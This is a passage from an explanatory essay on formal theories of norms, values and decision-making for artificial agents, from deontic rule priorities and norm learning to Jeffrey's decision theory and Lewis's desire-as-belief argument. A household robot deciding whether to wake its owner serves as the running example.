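Chisholm's story fits this pattern. One rule requires Jones to go, or failing that, not to say he is coming. Another requires him to tell his neighbours he is coming if he goes. When he stays at home, the second rule doesn't apply, and the only duty he can still fulfil is to keep quiet. However, the second rule no longer implies in advance that he ought to announce a visit he ought to make, so somebody would have to add a rule for that.

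The household robot could use two rules:

- r1: owner asleep ⇒ don't wake him ⊙ apologise
- r2: house on fire ⇒ wake him

The designer specifies that r2 takes priority over r1. On an ordinary night, the robot must let him sleep, and must apologise if it wakes him. When it learns of a fire, it withdraws the conclusion that it must let him sleep, and concludes that it must wake him. It doesn't have to apologise, because the duty to let him sleep is not in force and so the robot hasn't violated it. In standard deontic logic, by contrast, new information can never remove a conclusion. If the designer forgot to rank the rules, they would block each other during a fire, and the robot would have no duty to wake him or to let him sleep.

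Governatori and colleagues use the same notation for wants. In their example, Alice would like to visit John on Saturdays, or failing that to visit her parents, or failing that to watch a film. All three are desires, and her first choice, visiting John, is her goal. If she believes he is away, she intends to visit her parents. If he is at home but the law forbids visitors, she may still intend to visit him, though her "social intention", which must not violate any norm, is to visit her parents. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all these attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of the agent's rulebook.

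The agent's attitudes are now open to inspection, and the agent can infer some of them from others. But r1 has no credence attached, so the robot can't be 70 per cent confident in it. The designer ranked r2 above r1, perhaps from a sensible judgement about what matters more, but the robot's rules don't include the reason for that judgement.

### Ordering beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

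Software agents often store beliefs, desires and intentions separately, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. An intention is an aim the agent has already committed to. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues added obligations as a fourth component and named the result after the four initials. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) present BOID as an extension of an earlier logic by Richmond Thomason, which handled only conflicts between beliefs and desires.

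Each component proposes conclusions, and the architecture must settle conflicts between them. Suppose a message arrives at night, and the robot has a desire rule, "if there is a message, wake him", and an obligation rule, "if it is night, don't wake him". The robot lets him sleep if obligations take priority over desires, and wakes him if desires take priority. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) says that the way an agent resolves conflicts determines its type. An agent that puts obligations before desires is called social, and one that puts beliefs first is called realistic. A realistic robot won't adopt the goal of delivering a message it believes it has lost, however much it wants to.

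The architecture also feeds tentative conclusions back into the four components before the agent commits itself. If the robot is considering waking the owner, a belief rule might add that this will wake his baby, which might then trigger another obligation. The output is a set of goals for an ordinary planning program. A later version, described in *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), is meant to make explicit how an agent reasons about which future goals to adopt and which to put first.

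Unlike a sentence added to the robot's beliefs, an obligation in this architecture is connected to action from the start. This is because of the order of the components, not because the robot has judged the obligation correct. The rule "if it is night, don't wake him" would work the same way whether the robot had judged that waking people is wrong or its owner had merely typed the rule in. A single global order of components is also rather crude. People who usually put duty before desire may still break a trivial promise for something they want badly, so a realistic agent would probably need to rank individual rules as well.

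### Deriving preferences from values

The rules so far mostly specify what an agent must do, without specifying what is good or bad about it. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, propose storing the two separately. A theory of the good labels actions in context as good or bad, as in "stealing is bad". A theory of the right then weighs these labels against laws, desires and abilities to find an acceptable action. For example, a starving orphan who steals an apple may be doing something bad but acceptable. The two theories correspond to evaluative and normative beliefs, and a list of values alone does not determine what the agent chooses.

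Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, fills part of that gap with a precise rule. The logic has an operator for what an agent knows, another for what it values, and a third for what it prefers. An agent compares only situations that are possible as far as it knows, and its values determine its preferences:

v is at least as good as w if and only if v satisfies every one of the agent's values that w satisfies

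In Lorini's example, two robots need to charge their batteries, but an obstacle blocks the charger. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other robot. Each knows that it can charge only if at least one of them clears the obstacle, and that a robot that clears it alone has been exploited. In any situation that satisfies both of the first robot's values, the obstacle has been cleared, and the second robot can't have cleared it alone. The first robot must therefore have helped, so clearing the obstacle is its only rational choice. The same argument applies to the second robot, so both choices follow from the robots' values and knowledge, without a rule about obstacles.

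The proof assumes that each robot can satisfy all its values at once, but the household robot may be unable to. If it values both the owner's sleep and the prompt delivery of his messages, waiting satisfies only the first and waking him only the second. Neither set of satisfied values includes the other, so the two options are incomparable, and the robot can rationally choose either. This holds whether the message is about a parcel or a dying relative, because values have no weights in this logic.

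Lorini also shows that acquiring a new value can break a tie between two options but can never make incomparable options comparable, because each still satisfies a value that the other doesn't. Suppose the robot could wake the owner by calling him or by turning on a lamp, and both are equally good until it starts to value a guest's sleep as well. Calling would wake the guest, so the lamp becomes better. But the robot still can't compare the lamp with waiting. To do so, it would have to give up a value or rank its values, and Lorini leaves both possibilities for later work.

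Unlike Dubislav's method, the logic doesn't imply that an agent that values delivering the message also values delivering it or burning it. Nor does it imply that an agent that values each of two things values having both. In Lorini's example, Mary wants to invite Ann to her party and wants to invite Bob, but doesn't want to invite both, because they have just split up. The only inference that always works is substitution. If an agent knows that two descriptions apply to exactly the same situations and values one, it also values the other. Jørgensen's dilemma doesn't arise, because "the robot values his sleep" is an ordinary statement about the robot that can be true or false.

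For the same reason, the logic cannot express the idea that the robot might be wrong to value his sleep. The logic also assumes that the robot knows all its values, so the robot can be wrong about very little here. Its evaluations are knowledge of which situations satisfy the values it happens to have.

### Norms with degrees of support

Someone still has to supply the rules and values, and they vary too much with the setting to all be entered by hand. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle showed 100 people pictures of everyday places, such as a library or a boardroom, and asked what one is allowed, supposed or forbidden to do there. For each of eight places, they listed the seven actions that people most often said one is supposed to do. Ninety-five per cent of these actions appeared on only one list.

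They therefore attach a context to every norm, together with two numbers that form an interval showing how well the evidence supports it. In their library example, the interval for the duty to be quiet is 0.9 to 1, which is narrow and close to 1, so the learner has strong evidence that the duty exists. The interval for the ban on talking is 0.3 to 0.6, so the learner has little evidence for or against it. Their program updates these intervals as it processes each person's answers to questions about what is permitted.

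They also suggest that a robot could treat a person's silence in a library as a sign that she endorses being quiet there. This inference is risky because people often do things they disapprove of. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that turns English sentences into records with separate entries for how people judge an action and how often they do it. The program can therefore represent that cheating is common and that most people think it impermissible.

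### A theory of testimony

In 2024 the same two researchers presented a formal theory of how an agent could learn a society's norms from what people say. They represent a normative belief as four items: a set of agents, a behaviour, a context and a deontic status. The status may be obligatory, impermissible or optional (neither required nor forbidden). A statement may leave the exact status open. "You don't have to wear shoes" means only that wearing them is omissible, which covers both optional and impermissible. Testimony has the same structure, except that a speaker replaces the set of agents and a fifth item records the situation in which she spoke.

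Their example is a visit to an island whose inhabitants are called the Flarps. In the library, a friend named Mary whispers that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Later a barista, Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put on his shoes. The theory says how to combine such remarks, and it starts from five axioms:

- Conjunctive pooling: combined testimony supports whatever the individual statements agree on.
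- Commutativity: it makes no difference who spoke first.
- Associativity: it makes no difference how the learner groups the statements, so it can update as it goes along.
- Idempotence: going over the same remark again adds nothing.
- Non-dictatorship: no speaker's testimony completely wipes out another's.

The learner also has to judge each speaker's reliability, meaning how likely they are to be reporting their real belief. Mary was free to speak her mind, while Demarcus was under pressure, so the learner gives her remark a reliability of 0.9 and his 0.3. Nobody can directly observe whether a speaker is sincere, so the theory assumes that the learner asks how often it would itself be truthful in the same position. The researchers admit that this creates a problem for a new robot, which has no experience of hiding its views from a boss.

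To combine the remarks, they use belief functions, which come from a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. A probability function has to divide all its weight among the exact answers. A belief function can give weight to a set of answers without dividing it further. Mary's remark puts 0.9 on "omissible". The other 0.1 is the chance that her remark reveals nothing about her beliefs, so it stays on the full set of three statuses. Demarcus's remark puts 0.3 on "obligatory" and leaves 0.7 on the full set. Multiplying the weights gives four combinations:

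| | Mary: omissible (0.9) | Mary: any status (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Contradiction, 0.27 | Obligatory, 0.03 |
| Demarcus: any status (0.7) | Omissible, 0.63 | Any status, 0.07 |

Shoes can't be both obligatory and omissible, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.27 and divides the other weights by the remaining 0.73. That leaves about 0.863 on omissible, 0.041 on obligatory and 0.096 on the full set.

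The learner can calculate two figures for any answer. Its belief in the answer is the weight that definitely supports it, and the answer's plausibility is all the weight that doesn't contradict it. For "omissible" these are 0.863 and 0.863 + 0.096, or about 0.96. The learner accepts an answer if the average of the two is at least 0.9, a threshold the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. Here the average is 0.91, so it concludes that the Flarps think wearing shoes in public is omissible. For both "optional" and "impermissible", the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.96. The learner therefore has fairly strong evidence that shoes are not required, but none about whether they are forbidden.

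### The modified rule and its proofs

Dempster's rule violates two of the axioms. If the learner trusted Mary completely, Demarcus's remark would have no effect, because all of his 0.3 would be assigned to the contradiction. The modified rule prevents this by reserving some doubt, by default 0.1, whenever a piece of testimony leaves none. Mary's 1.0 then becomes 0.9, and the calculation comes out as before. A strange side effect is that a speaker with a reliability of 0.95 counts for more than one the learner trusts completely, because her testimony already leaves some doubt and the rule leaves her figure unchanged.

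Dempster's rule also lets a learner become more confident by counting the same remark twice. Under the modified rule, the learner tracks which remarks have gone into each result. If one body of evidence contains another, the learner keeps the larger one. If the two have nothing in common, the learner combines them with Dempster's rule. If they partly overlap, the modified rule doesn't define a result.

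This stops the learner from counting the same remark more than once, but one speaker can still make many remarks. If Demarcus shouted at seven different customers, the theory would treat the shouts as seven separate pieces of evidence. Together they would put about 0.92 on "obligatory", and combining them with Mary's remark would leave 0.53 on "obligatory" and 0.43 on "omissible". Yet he might have shouted all seven times because his boss was standing behind him. The researchers recognise that one speaker can flood the system with testimony, and suggest counting only each person's most recent testimony.

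The learner provably never accepts two incompatible statuses for the same behaviour if the threshold is above one half. If it accepts that the Flarps think something obligatory, it also accepts that they think it permissible. The time needed to answer a question grows in proportion to the amount of testimony.

They deliberately leave out one familiar inference. If a society thinks that harming people is impermissible, and war involves harming people, it doesn't follow that the society thinks war is impermissible, because people often fail to draw such conclusions. Leaving the inference out is reasonable in a theory that predicts what people believe. But a robot working out its own obligations would need some inference of this kind. Otherwise, it could accept that it mustn't wake its owner and still treat ringing a bell beside his bed as permissible.

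### Could a Bayesian supply the priors?

The researchers reject ordinary probabilities mainly because they see no source for the prior and conditional probabilities that conditionalisation requires. Nobody can observe other people's normative beliefs as they can observe dice rolls. A Bayesian can reply that designers routinely supply priors, as they did for the agents that learned norms by watching one another gather apples. The 0.9 for Mary's reliability also comes from introspection and guesswork, and if that is acceptable, a rough prior seems acceptable too.

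A Bayesian learner can use the same figures. Suppose it takes Mary's 0.9 to mean that her remark is ten times as likely if shoes are omissible as if they are obligatory, and Demarcus's 0.3 to mean that his shout is 0.7 times as likely if they are omissible as if they are obligatory. If it starts with a credence of one third in each status, it ends with 0.07 in obligatory and about 0.47 in each of the other two. Its credence in "omissible" is then 0.93, which lies between the belief function's 0.86 and 0.96.

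The result depends on the prior. If the visitor had learned that 99 out of 100 similar islands require shoes, her final credence in "omissible" would be only 0.07. This is far outside the belief function's range, so the range doesn't cover every reasonable prior. She could add her knowledge of the other islands to the belief function as further evidence, and would then get the same 0.07. So the theory doesn't need a prior, but a learner with relevant background knowledge should still use that knowledge.

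The remaining disagreement is about what to do without such knowledge. The Bayesian has to divide her credence between "optional" and "impermissible", although neither remark bears on the choice. A belief function leaves the weight undivided, which represents the evidence more faithfully. This is enough for a visitor who wants to go barefoot, because "omissible" means that she may. A visitor with cold feet wants to know how likely it is that shoes are forbidden, and the belief function only places that probability between 0 and 0.96. To weigh cold feet against giving offence, she needs something closer to the Bayesian's single number.

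### One norm for a whole society

Under the theory, a belief held by one member of a group counts as a belief of the group, so two remarks can settle what all the Flarps think, including those who never spoke. The theory also treats disagreement as uncertainty about a single shared norm. If Mary and Demarcus were both 0.9 reliable, the learner would assign about 0.47 to each side. But the most likely explanation would be that both were telling the truth and the Flarps were divided, which none of the three statuses can express.

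Even if the learner gets the norm right, it has learned only what the Flarps believe, as the researchers intend. In their earlier work, a speaker's reliability measured how far the learner trusted her morally, so the learner could not learn the norms of an immoral society, where it would trust nobody. Under the new theory it can learn those norms, but the researchers warn that an AI system should not act on the results without explicit moral guardrails, for which they have proposed a set of moral axioms.

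The notation could represent the robot's own judgement. A designer could replace the Flarps with the robot and write that the robot evaluates waking the owner at night as impermissible. But only members of a group can testify about what the group believes. If the robot were the only member, the only admissible evidence would be its own statements, which could show what it thinks but not whether it is right.

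## Probability and value in one framework

The designs described so far keep the robot's description of the facts separate from whatever guides its choices, such as a table of utilities, scores from moral theories or a ranked list of rules. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory that needs only one list of propositions, each with a probability and a desirability. The list includes propositions about what the agent will do, and it can include propositions about what is good.

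### Jeffrey's desirability

The desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways in which A could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × V(A and S)

The sum runs over any set of possibilities S that exclude one another and cover every case.

The robot in the earlier example has credence 0.5 that waking its owner is a serious wrong (−8), credence 0.5 that it does not matter, and credence 0.3 that the message is urgent. If its doubts about wrongness and urgency are independent, "the robot wakes him" can be true in four ways.

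| How it could be true | Probability, if he is woken | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, a serious wrong | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Urgent, does not matter | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Not urgent, a serious wrong | 0.35 | −8 | −2.8 |
| Not urgent, does not matter | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to −1, and waiting is worth 0, so the robot lets him sleep. It could also have grouped the possibilities only by how much waking him matters morally. Waking him has a desirability of −5 if it is a serious wrong and 3 if it does not matter, and the average is again −1. The formula gives the same answer for every grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that Jeffrey therefore does not need to distinguish desirability from expected desirability. An outcome in one calculation can be an uncertain prospect in the next.

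This suits an agent that has doubts about value. "Waking him is a serious wrong" is in the same list as "the message is urgent", and if an argument raised the robot's credence in it from 0.5 to 0.8, the desirability of waking him would fall to −3.4. But the formula does not determine what should raise that credence, or the −8. A robot could be certain that waking him is a serious wrong and still give waking him a desirability of 10. Lewis's theorem concerns whether a rational agent's desires must follow its beliefs about goodness.

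Jeffrey's agent also has fewer strange things to rank, because it ranks only propositions that it thinks could be true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay that favours Jeffrey's framework, notes that Savage's agent must rank every function from states to outcomes, including an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. However, Jeffrey's agent has to assign probabilities to its own acts, much as an onlooker would.

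### Why certainty removes desirability

Desirability differs from goodness in a way that matters for an agent that has to report its evaluations. On the usual reading, which Savage suggested to Jeffrey, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A tautology, such as "he sleeps until morning or he doesn't", is no news at all, so Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. The tautology's two halves must then average to zero:

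P(sleeps) × V(sleeps) + P(doesn't) × V(doesn't) = 0

Suppose the robot always values a full night's sleep 4 units more than a broken one. Once it has a credence that he will sleep through the night, the equation determines the desirability of each.

| Credence that he will sleep | Desirability of "he sleeps" | Desirability of "he doesn't" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 |

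As the robot becomes certain that he will sleep, the weight of "he doesn't" in the average approaches 0, so the value of "he sleeps" must approach the tautology's value of 0. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) illustrates this with someone who is almost sure that she will survive the day. She would hardly be excited to learn that she will, but she would be devastated to learn that she won't. Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire what they already believe to be true, and noted that Socrates makes a similar claim in Plato's *Symposium*. Lewis's theorem instead assumes that a proposition's desirability does not depend on its probability.

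Sleep becomes less desirable as it becomes more likely, which an objectivist about value may find odd. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* replies that the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay the same throughout, since only the numbers that represent it change. In the table, the gap between the two outcomes is always 4. So if the owner asks how much his sleep matters, the robot should report the gap. The desirability of "he sleeps" would mislead him, because it is almost zero on a quiet night.

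### One ranking, many splits

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a ranking of propositions can be represented by probabilities and desirabilities if it meets certain conditions. These include completeness, transitivity and continuity, as well as two conditions specific to this theory, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if A and B are mutually exclusive, "A or B" never ranks above both or below both. Impartiality concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable.

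Suppose two pieces of news are both worth 0, and a third is worth 10 and has a probability of 0.1. If the first has a probability of 0.1, "the first or the third" is worth (0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = 5. If the second has a probability of 0.3, "the second or the third" is worth 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. An observer who sees that the agent prefers the first combination can infer that the agent finds the first piece of news less probable than the second. Impartiality requires that if two propositions come out equally probable in this test, they do so whatever the third proposition is. Jeffrey admitted that this condition has little intuitive appeal, writing, "The axiom is there because we need it".

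Even when a ranking meets all the conditions, it usually fits more than one pair of functions. If the tautology has a desirability of 0, an observer can choose a number c and replace the original pair with this one:

new P(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × V(A))

new V(A) = V(A) / (1 + c × V(A))

The only restriction is that 1 + c × V(A) must be positive for every proposition A. The new probabilities still add up to 1, and the new desirabilities rank the propositions in the same order as before.

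For example, suppose the original robot, which is certain that waking him lowers value by 4, gives each of its two acts a probability of 0.5. Before the second call, the tautology has a desirability of −0.5, so we add 0.5 to every desirability to bring the tautology's to zero. The last two columns show the result of choosing c = 0.2.

| Possibility | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
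|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woken, urgent | 0.15 | 6.5 | 0.345 | 2.83 |
| Woken, not urgent | 0.35 | −3.5 | 0.105 | −11.67 |
| Left asleep, urgent | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.45 |
| Left asleep, not urgent | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.45 |

Waking him is worth −0.5 on the first description and −0.56 on the second, while waiting is worth 0.5 and 0.45, so the robot waits on both. On the first, its credence that the message is urgent is only 0.3. On the second, that credence is 0.51, but the robot gains less from delivering an urgent message and assigns a strongly negative value to waking him when the message isn't urgent. It also treats its own act as evidence, since its credence in urgency is 0.77 if it wakes him and 0.30 if it doesn't.

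Abram Demski found the same correlation when he worked through an example with two paths and two possible worlds. In *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, he presents a geometric version of the idea, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow on a graph, with its probability P on the horizontal axis and P × V on the vertical axis, where V is its desirability. The arrow's slope is therefore V. Joining two mutually exclusive propositions with "or" adds their arrows. Rotating all the arrows together changes every slope but, within limits, keeps the slopes in the same order. Vladimir Nesov had already observed in *Bayesian Utility* that desirability can be written as one measure divided by another, which puts probability and utility "on equal footing".

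Offering the robot bets does not settle which split is right, because in Jeffrey's theory bets are just more propositions in the ranking. The split is unique only if desirabilities have no limit in either direction, in which case any c other than 0 would give some proposition a negative probability. To make the split unique without that requirement, the philosopher James Joyce adds conditions on the agent's judgments of which propositions are more probable, and Richard Bradley adds "if" statements to the ranking. Savage's theory gets a unique split by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that no choice can test that assumption.

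The line between belief and value is therefore partly conventional for an observer who knows only the agent's preferences. Other evidence can still favour one way of dividing them. If three in ten messages at this hour turn out to be urgent, and the robot stores a figure of 0.3 based on its sensors and memory, there is little reason to say it believes the probability is 0.51. Commenters on Demski's post similarly argue that one can derive probabilities from conditions on belief alone before bringing in value. But an engineer who trained the robot only on which option to prefer could not ask it to correct its values and leave its beliefs alone, because its preferences do not determine which numbers represent beliefs and which represent values.

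### Demski's case against utility functions

An agent's beliefs affect how desirable it finds almost everything. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz tries to factor out this influence by considering maximally specific propositions, which describe a world completely. Traditionally, a utility function assigns values to these completely described worlds. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that an agent can do without such a function.

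He opposes a view he calls reductive utility. It holds that possible worlds are, more or less, complete physical configurations of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences come from a function that gives each world a number, and that a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy from a description of the world. On this view, any moral fact the agent could be unsure about must follow from the physical facts, so an agent that knows everything physical about a world has no further uncertainty about how good that world is. The function must also include a way to identify beauty, consciousness or sleep, since worlds are described only in terms of particles.

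Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. The agent assigns expected values to events, such as "he sleeps until morning", and the expected value of an event must equal the probability-weighted average of the expected values of the parts it is divided into. Complete worlds need not exist, since it may always be possible to add detail to a description. Tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience. Demski doubts that humans have even approximate utility functions, but finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

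In his main example, an agent gets a utility of 10 if it presses a button on any day, and −10 if it never does. A string of digits can represent each possible world, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program that computes utility would search for the 1. In the world where the agent never presses the button, the search goes on forever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a later 1. This simple preference is therefore not a computable function of worlds.

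An agent that computes expectations can handle the preference without evaluating an infinite string. Suppose it begins with a credence of 0.1 that it will never press the button, and spreads the other 0.9 over the coming days, halving the probability each day. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After five days without a press, its credence that it never will has risen to 0.78, and its expected utility has fallen to −5.6. Pressing the button at once is worth 10, so a sensible agent would do so on the first day.

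Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them through further computation. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, provided nobody could too easily exploit them with a set of bets that it is bound to lose. The household robot's penalty for waking the owner could then be an estimate that changes as the robot thinks, without any new observation. This is closer than conditionalisation to how people revise value judgements. However, the agent's estimates need not converge on the truth. If waiting had some real benefit, the agent could put off pressing the button forever, while always coherently believing that it would press it one day. Demski counts this as an open problem in getting such systems to do what we want.

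A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that tying values to fundamental physics is a mistake, since an agent's physics may change, but thinks the essay contains only hints of a solution. The essay does not specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how observations should change the desirability of those propositions. The reviewer also claims that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, can handle changes in the agent's world-model while keeping a utility function, although it has its own drawbacks.

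The reviewer's strongest objection is a variant of the button example. Somebody picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can find out what happens on a given day by running the program. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Moving from worlds to events therefore does not always make the expectations computable.

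This limits the argument from computability but does not affect the rest of Demski's case. In a later comment he concedes that he had bundled several points together and "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". One can define utility on events without caring about uncomputable cases. The main advantage for an agent that has to revise its evaluations is that moral doubt no longer has to be doubt about some physical detail. The drawback is that the agent's expectations are no longer expectations of anything. If the robot's estimate of the penalty moves from 4 to 6 and remains coherent, the theory provides no way to tell whether the new estimate is closer to the truth.

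### Revising values by refining them

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) uses Jeffrey's framework to show why an agent should reflect on its values. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange that both want. At first, each thinks that sharing it is worth no more than fighting over it. Then they consider how they could divide it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving each the part they want is better for both than fighting, while giving each the other part is worse for both.

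In refinement, the agent splits an act A into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", which it had not previously considered separately. It does not know in advance what values the parts will have, but its present value for A must equal the value it expects A to have after reflection. If it expected to value A more highly afterwards, it should already do so.

Suppose the second call has come and waking the owner is worth 2.3. The robot realises that it could wake him with a lamp or by calling him, and had been equally likely to do either. After thinking further, it values the lamp at 3.3 and calling him at 1.3. The average is still 2.3, but the robot can now choose the lamp and gain 1. London and Mohseni prove that refining one of the agent's best acts always has positive expected value if the agent is uncertain about what it will find, because it can then choose the best of the more specific acts instead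 of settling for the average. The calculation does not include the time spent thinking, which would matter if the sender were waiting.

The theorem gives a robot a reason to examine its evaluations, which a fixed table of utilities does not. But the revision in the orange example is modest. The arborist already cared about propagating rare plants and has only discovered what that implies for this orange. London and Mohseni describe refinement as making the commitments an agent already endorses more precise. Learning that propagating rare plants was not worth caring about would be a deeper revision, and the theorem does not explain what could cause it.

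### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, has no separate measure of value. The agent has a model of hidden states s and of the observations o that they produce. Its preferences are also probabilities, P(o), over what it will observe. An observation that it strongly prefers has a high prior probability. The agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy, and favours plans with low scores:

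G(π) = KL[Q(o given π), P(o)] + average of H(o given s)

Q(o given π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the plan. The first term, risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this forecast and the preferred probabilities, so it is zero when they match. The second term, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects. H is entropy, which is zero when only one observation is possible.

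Suppose the robot's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for seeing a pleased owner and 0.1 for seeing an annoyed one. He will be pleased if it wakes him for an urgent message or lets him sleep through a trivial one, and annoyed otherwise. The robot can read his face perfectly, so the ambiguity is zero. With a credence of 0.3 that the message is urgent, the scores are:

- Wake him: 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.03
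- Wait: 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.15

The robot waits at first. After the second call, its credence is 0.63 and the scores are 0.26 for waking him and 0.83 for waiting, so it chooses the lower score and wakes him. If the bedroom were so dark that the robot could read his face no more accurately than by tossing a coin, the ambiguity of waking him would be 0.69 and the total score for waking him would be 1.20, so the robot would wait.

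A designer can turn utilities into preferred probabilities by assigning exponentially higher probabilities to better observations, but the resulting agent does not simply maximise utility. A plan certain to please the owner would score 0.11, where lower is better, because its forecast probability of pleasing him is 1 and the preferred probability is 0.9. A plan with a one in ten chance of annoying him would match the preferred probability exactly and score 0. The robot would choose the second plan because the formula also rewards learning about the hidden state from his reaction. Designers who want curious agents consider this an advantage, but the owner might prefer the plan that is certain to please him.

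The 0.9 prior represents only that the owner will be pleased, not that pleasing him is good. Even as a prediction it is odd, since the robot forecasts only a 0.3 probability that he will be pleased if it wakes him. When the forecast differs from the prior, the robot changes its plan instead of correcting the prior. By the test of direction of fit, the prior therefore behaves like an item on the shopping list. Treating it as an ordinary belief would give worse results. If the 0.9 had the weight of ten past mornings, nine of them pleasant, then ten more mornings with an annoyed owner would lower it to 0.45, and the robot would then prefer to annoy him.

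One reply is that the prior describes what kind of thing the agent is. A fish "expects" to be in water, and a fish that stopped acting on this expectation would soon die. A participant in the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* holds a similar view, that anything that persists as a thing must be minimising expected free energy. The same participant suggests that "values and beliefs are the same type", so that every change of belief is a change of value, though often too small to affect behaviour. The participants describe much of their discussion as speculative.

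The reply may explain why the same mathematics can describe both belief and desire in a living creature, but it does not show that the creature judges anything to be good. A fish can survive in water without any view on whether it should. Jeffrey's theory is open to a similar complaint. As *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* mentions, "desiredness" might be a better name for his V, because it need not represent what is actually desirable. But his theory can at least include the proposition "waking him is a serious wrong", as well as assign a desirability to waking him.

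A designer could also add the claim to an active inference model as a hidden state. The robot could then state the claim, doubt it and give it a probability of 0.5. To revise that probability, however, the robot would need to know how the observations it should expect if waking him were wrong differ from those it should expect if waking him were harmless. The formula for expected free energy takes the probabilities of these observations as given.

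## Can believing that something is good replace wanting it?

A robot that gives some credence to "waking him is a serious wrong" also assigns a separate desirability to waking him, and nothing so far requires the two to agree. The design would be simpler if the robot's confidence that something is good could serve as its desire for it. A designer could then remove the desirabilities, and any argument that changed the robot's moral beliefs would automatically change its conduct.

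David Lewis turned this idea into an equation in order to refute it. Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, defended the Humean thesis that "we are moved entirely by desire" against an opponent who thinks that beliefs about what is good can move us too. For each proposition A, let Å (pronounced "A-halo") be the value proposition that A is good. The Desire-as-Belief thesis is that every rational agent satisfies this equation for every A:

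V(A) = P(Å)

Credences run from 0 to 1, so desirabilities must too, with 0 for what is certainly bad and 1 for what is certainly good. If a robot has credence 0.4 that it would be good for someone to wake the owner tonight, it must desire this to degree 0.4.

The equation is a requirement on rational agents. It would fail as a description of people, who often don't want what they think is good. Lewis took it to be an anti-Humean thesis, but Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that a Humean can accept it, because belief and desire could be separate states that a rational agent keeps consistent with each other. They also point out that Å could mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, rather than that A is objectively good, so the result also matters to a designer who thinks value is just a matter of preference.

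In *Doing What Is Best*, Christian Piller objects that Lewis's argument would prove too much. Every theory of rational choice, Piller argues, implies that agents should want to do what they believe is best by that theory's standard. If no belief could rationally require a desire, nobody could knowingly follow any such theory, including the decision theory Lewis favoured. This is a good reason to suspect Lewis's proof, but it doesn't show where the mistake is.

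### Lewis's two refutations

Lewis published a second and simpler refutation in 1996. It combines the thesis with conditionalisation and an assumption now called Invariance, which is that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. The first half of the proof has four steps:

1. Before the agent learns A, the thesis requires that V(A) = P(Å).
2. The thesis must still hold afterwards, so the new V(A) = P(Å given A).
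3. By Invariance, the old and new values of V(A) are equal.
4. Therefore P(Å) = P(Å given A), which means that A and Å are independent.

The conclusion is odd because it implies that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. In Piller's example, John joins a party only when he is in a good mood, and when he is, the party is a success. His arrival is surely evidence that it is good that he came.

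The second half of the proof shows that the independence doesn't last. Let A be "someone wakes the owner tonight", and suppose the robot has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.4 in Å. If the two are independent, the robot divides its credence as in the middle column below. It then learns that at least one of A and Å is true.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
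| Someone wakes him, and that would be good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Someone wakes him, and that would not be good | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| Nobody wakes him, though it would be good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Nobody wakes him, and it would not be good | 0.3 | 0 |

The credence in Å rises from 0.4 to 0.571, so the thesis sets the desirability of A at 0.571. The credence in Å given A is still 0.4, because the credences in the two rows in which someone wakes him have risen in the same proportion. If the robot then learned that someone had woken him, its credence in Å would fall to 0.4, and so would the desirability of A, which would violate Invariance. The robot can avoid the contradiction only by not conditionalising, and Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis.

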